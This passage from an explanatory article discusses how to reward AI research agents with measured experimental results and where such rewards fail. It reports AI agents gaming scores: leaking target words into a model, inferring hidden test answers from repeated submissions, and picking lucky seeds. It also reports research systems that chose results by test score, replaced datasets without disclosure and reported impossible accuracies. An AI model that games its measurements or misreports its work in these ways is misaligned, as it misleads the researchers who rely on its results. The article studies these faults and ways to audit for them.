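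A critic model that helps an expert find flaws may miss the same flaws as the policy or its grader. Suppose an expert working alone finds a serious flaw 40% of the time and a critic finds it 50% of the time, independently. Together they find it $1 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ of the time. But if the critic is the model that graded the training, the flaws that remain after training are mostly ones it misses. If it finds only 10% of them, the pair finds 46%. If the expert also trusts the critic and looks less carefully, finding only 30% themselves, the pair finds 37%, which is less than the 40% the expert would find without help.

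A critic from a different model family should share fewer of these blind spots. Experts can also write down their own objections before they read the critic's, which takes little effort and keeps them from relying on the critic too much.

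## Rewarding experimental results instead of ratings

All the remedies so far still base the reward on an opinion, either an expert's or that of a model imitating one. When experiments take few resources, a developer can instead test the agent's idea and reward the measured result. Confident prose doesn't raise this execution reward, because a proposal's wording can affect it only by changing the experiment.

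### Turning ideas into experiments

In the ideation-execution study, people spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated that step in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their system takes an idea in ordinary language and returns a score. A language model writes ten versions of the necessary code changes and can revise any that don't fit the existing code up to twice. The system takes the first version that fits, finds free graphics processors and runs the experiment. If the code crashes, the idea scores zero.

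The team set two research tasks. The first was to find a better way to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and the second was to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. On the second task, every run lasted 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

Si and colleagues first used the system for search, without training the model that proposed the ideas. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed 50 or 80 ideas. Some combined earlier successes, and others had to differ from what it had already tried.

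| | Starting method | Best idea from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to reach the target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

In mathematics, the search scored 0.6 points higher than the best human result, which came from a student on a Stanford course. This lead means little because both figures are the highest of many noisy scores. On the speed problem, the best entry on a public leaderboard was nine times as fast as the best idea from the search. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding clearly better ideas in later rounds, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

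An execution reward has no rater or grader error, but it can be wrong when the coding model fails to implement a good idea. Of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's mathematics ideas, 84% ran when it coded them itself, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 coded them. A score of zero can therefore mean that the idea was too hard for the coding model.

### A higher average without a better best idea

Si and colleagues then used execution rewards to train Qwen3-30B with GRPO. On the speed problem, each batch contained 128 ideas, and running them all at once took 1,024 graphics processors. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 batches. On the mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%. The best score in each batch fluctuated with no clear trend.

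Even the higher average may not mean better ideas, because crashes count as zero. The share of mathematics ideas that ran without crashing rose from 53% to 71%, which could explain the whole gain if every idea that ran had only matched the 48% baseline.

The policy had settled on ideas that were easy to code. At the start of training, 51 of the 128 speed ideas were one of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. One change replaces a standard method of rescaling the numbers inside the network with another, and the other averages the model's weights over recent checkpoints. The policy's reasoning before each idea also became shorter. Early in training, the ideas with the longest reasoning had been less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated.

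A developer wants a chatbot's average score to be higher because every user gets one of its answers, but a researcher who tests 128 ideas can keep only the best. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while a bold one scores 0.70 in 1.5% of cases and otherwise fails. The averages are 0.50 and about 0.01, so ordinary training moves the policy towards safe ideas. But a batch of 128 different bold ideas has an 86% chance of containing at least one that scores 0.70.

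In Si and colleagues' training run, the number of ideas per batch outside the two favourites fell from 77 to 9. If each of those ideas had a 1.5% chance of being a breakthrough, the chance of a batch containing at least one would have fallen from 69% to 13%.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, replace that goal with one that favours the highest rewards:

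$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big(e^{\beta R}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this ranks ideas by their average reward, and as $\beta$ grows, the best outcomes count for more. In the example above, the safe idea gives $e^{0.5\beta}$ inside the logarithm and the bold one gives about $0.015\,e^{0.7\beta}$, so training favours the bold idea once $\beta$ is above 21.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a fresh copy of an open model on a single problem, for about $500, and keep only the best solution it finds. On one programming task, the resulting code ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The method also beat the best previous results on several other problems, some by a tiny margin. It restarts from its own earlier solutions, so the gains can't all be attributed to the new objective. Every problem also had a score that a program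 could calculate. *CURIO* (2026) points out that a large $\beta$ may reduce exploration of promising directions that score poorly at first.

### Variety in wording and variety in method

Si and colleagues also tried penalising ideas that shared many words with those in the previous batch. The overlap stopped growing, but the reward rose no faster than before, and they ended the experiment early. Word overlap may have been the wrong thing to measure.

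In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems. The reward came from a second model, the verifier, which was trained on past code changes to predict which new ones would work. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by 2% to 8%, while those of variety in method changed by 18% to 29%. The first model was describing the same few methods in different words. Its reward rose on the task it had trained on, but not on other tasks.

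Ideas became less varied as the verifier became more accurate. The most common family of methods made up 49.1% of ideas when the verifier ranked 55% of pairs correctly, 58.8% when it ranked 67% correctly, and 62.5% when it ranked 83% correctly. This comparison covers only three verifiers, but the result makes sense because a more accurate verifier rewards the strongest family more consistently. Developers therefore can't rely on reducing grader error to preserve variety.

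As a remedy, *REI* sorts ideas into families and lowers the reward for ideas from families that usually score well, except the best idea in each family. For example, suppose a family's usual reward is one standard deviation above that of the average family. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the correction strength is 0.5, every idea from that family except the best loses 0.05.

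The team built and tested the ideas in a commercial recommender system. At least one of the model's top three ideas worked 83% of the time with this correction and 79% without it, compared with 49% for human experts. Most of the model's advantage in this test therefore came from learning from past results rather than from the correction.

### When agents exploit the measurement

A measured result is still a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. While Si and colleagues were developing the speed problem, several ideas changed the small model so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. That lowers the loss without improving the model, so the team had to rewrite the test to prevent it.

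Agents found subtler exploits in an Anthropic experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\frac{\text{trained model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

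Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could not see the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions and receive a score as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others used changes in the score to infer some of the hidden answers. On mathematics and coding versions of the problem, they also found patterns in the data that revealed answers without using the weaker model's labels. The team had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions stopped the exploitation only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still exploited the score.

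Some of the progress was real, since the agents' best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The team then tried one of the other top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which could be noise, and the researchers suspect they adapted it poorly.

These agents also lost variety, even though nobody was training them. Without separate starting directions, they converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. Giving each agent a different direction largely prevented this without changing the reward.

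In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which Claude looked for ways to fix faults such as deception in other models. Its methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, and those of six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Both figures come from the benchmarks that the methods trained against, where exploitation of the benchmark would be hardest to detect.

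He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, measured how much of such a gain carries over to other tests. They had Claude Opus 4.7 edit the code for training or prompting small models, keeping each edit that improved a score. Over 500 steps, the number of different kinds of edit fell by 50% to 70%, though the code changes looked as varied as before. After 300 steps, the team tested the results on benchmarks the agent had never seen and compared them with edits picked at random from the model's first proposals.

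| Task | Agent's gain on its own score | Agent's gain on other benchmarks | Random edits' gain on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model (fall in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Writing prompts (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The last two columns multiply the published gains by the published share that carried over to the other benchmarks. The agent gained about twice as much as random editing on its own score, but hardly more on the other benchmarks. Some shortfall is expected, since progress on school mathematics needn't raise scores on a science quiz by as many points, but random editing faced the same benchmarks and roughly three quarters or more of its gain carried over.

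He and colleagues' remedy steers the agent towards rarer kinds of edit, rejects near-duplicates, and undoes recent changes when the gains stop appearing on a second benchmark. On a third set of benchmarks, which the method did not use, 74% of the gain carried over, up from 41%. Undoing changes alone raised the figure to 62%. The first two measures, which keep the ideas varied, reduced overfitting without using a second benchmark, raising the figure to 67% on their own.

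### Choosing which results to report

Some research agents run many experiments and then decide which to write up. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to choose between methods using validation data, then evaluate the chosen method once on separate test data. A system that tries twenty methods and reports the one with the best test score will usually report a method whose score was raised by luck.

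In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system's selection step five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that did not use test scores would choose the same experiment both times.

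| | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems also sometimes replaced the dataset they were given with a smaller or invented one, and didn't always mention this in the paper. For 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2, Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, but three of the papers reported 100%.

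Readers are unlikely to notice such faults in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model check projects for four kinds of fault, including selective reporting and the use of test data in training. Half the projects contained the fault being checked for. With only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. It caught 78.3% of the faults, up from 47.0%, and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects, down from 44.3%.

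The team planted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. False alarms would also be a bigger problem where faults are rarer. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. That accuracy is good enough to decide which projects a person should check, but not to reject papers automatically.

A grader used in training needs the same access, or it will reward selective reporting. Falck and colleagues' replication judge already inspects code and work logs. The logs should come from the system that runs the experiments, since a policy that writes its own logs could learn to leave out failures.

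### Where experiments can't supply the reward

Si and colleagues' training run on the speed problem tested about 8,700 ideas, spending up to 25 minutes on each. Nobody could run that many clinical trials, because each one needs consenting patients and often years of follow-up, and a bad idea can injure someone. A trial can measure a blood marker after six weeks instead of survival after five years, but the marker is another proxy and may improve without patients living longer.

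Laboratory biology falls in between. Luo and colleagues describe Robin, a system that proposes possible drugs and analyses the results while people do the laboratory work. A few dozen results can guide a project like this but are probably too few to train a policy. Records of past experiments could supplement these results, as they did for *REI*. However, past trials cover only treatments that people thought worth testing, so a model trained on them may misjudge unfamiliar ones, as a reward model does.

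Experiments also can't show whether a question is important. The search result shows that an idea cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but not whether faster training of a tiny model is worth a year of work. People made that judgement when they chose the problem.

The same results can support different views about what to do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave language models the findings of Si and colleagues' study and two possible follow-ups. GPT-OSS 120B chose to build a better coding agent, as Si and colleagues had proposed, because complex ideas kept failing to run. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to work on the training objective, because over 90% of ideas already ran in some tests. Both arguments are reasonable, and no result in the study shows which is right.

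Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste. They suggest that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, trying a wide variety of ideas might work just as well. That is plausible once someone has chosen a good score to optimise, but trying many ideas doesn't help with choosing the score.

### Combining results with ratings

It seems natural to reward both experimental results, which measure whether an idea works, and expert judgement, which can assess whether it matters. Si and colleagues suggest adding novelty and interestingness to the execution reward, but nobody seems to have tested such a mix on open-ended research ideas.

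The simplest way to combine experimental results with ratings is to add the two scores, but then an agent can raise whichever is easier. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A fashionable idea that scores 0 in its experiment and 0.9 in its rating would beat a dull one that scores 0.5 and 0.3, by 0.9 to 0.8. Multiplying the scores gives 0 and 0.15, so a persuasive proposal can't make up for a failed experiment. But multiplication also gives no credit for a failure that teaches researchers something, and an agent could still inflate the ratings of ideas that work.

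Si and colleagues tested a reward bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output. It stopped the policy's reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. Length is a much cruder target than novelty, though an agent can fake novelty too.

Another option is to keep ratings out of the reward. Experts would choose the problem and the measurements before training, and examine the best results afterwards, with their code and logs. Given as much time as Goel and colleagues' experts had, they could assess 300 ideas, about one in 29 of those in Si and colleagues' run. That is too few to supply a training signal, but plenty for checking the best ideas, which are the only ones that matter for discovery. But the policy never learns what experts consider important, so it may spend most of its experiments on improvements that nobody wants.

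In clinical research, the ratings have to come first because they determine which few ideas get a trial. An agent that had learned to impress reviewers could use up years of work and patients' goodwill before any result exposed the mistake.
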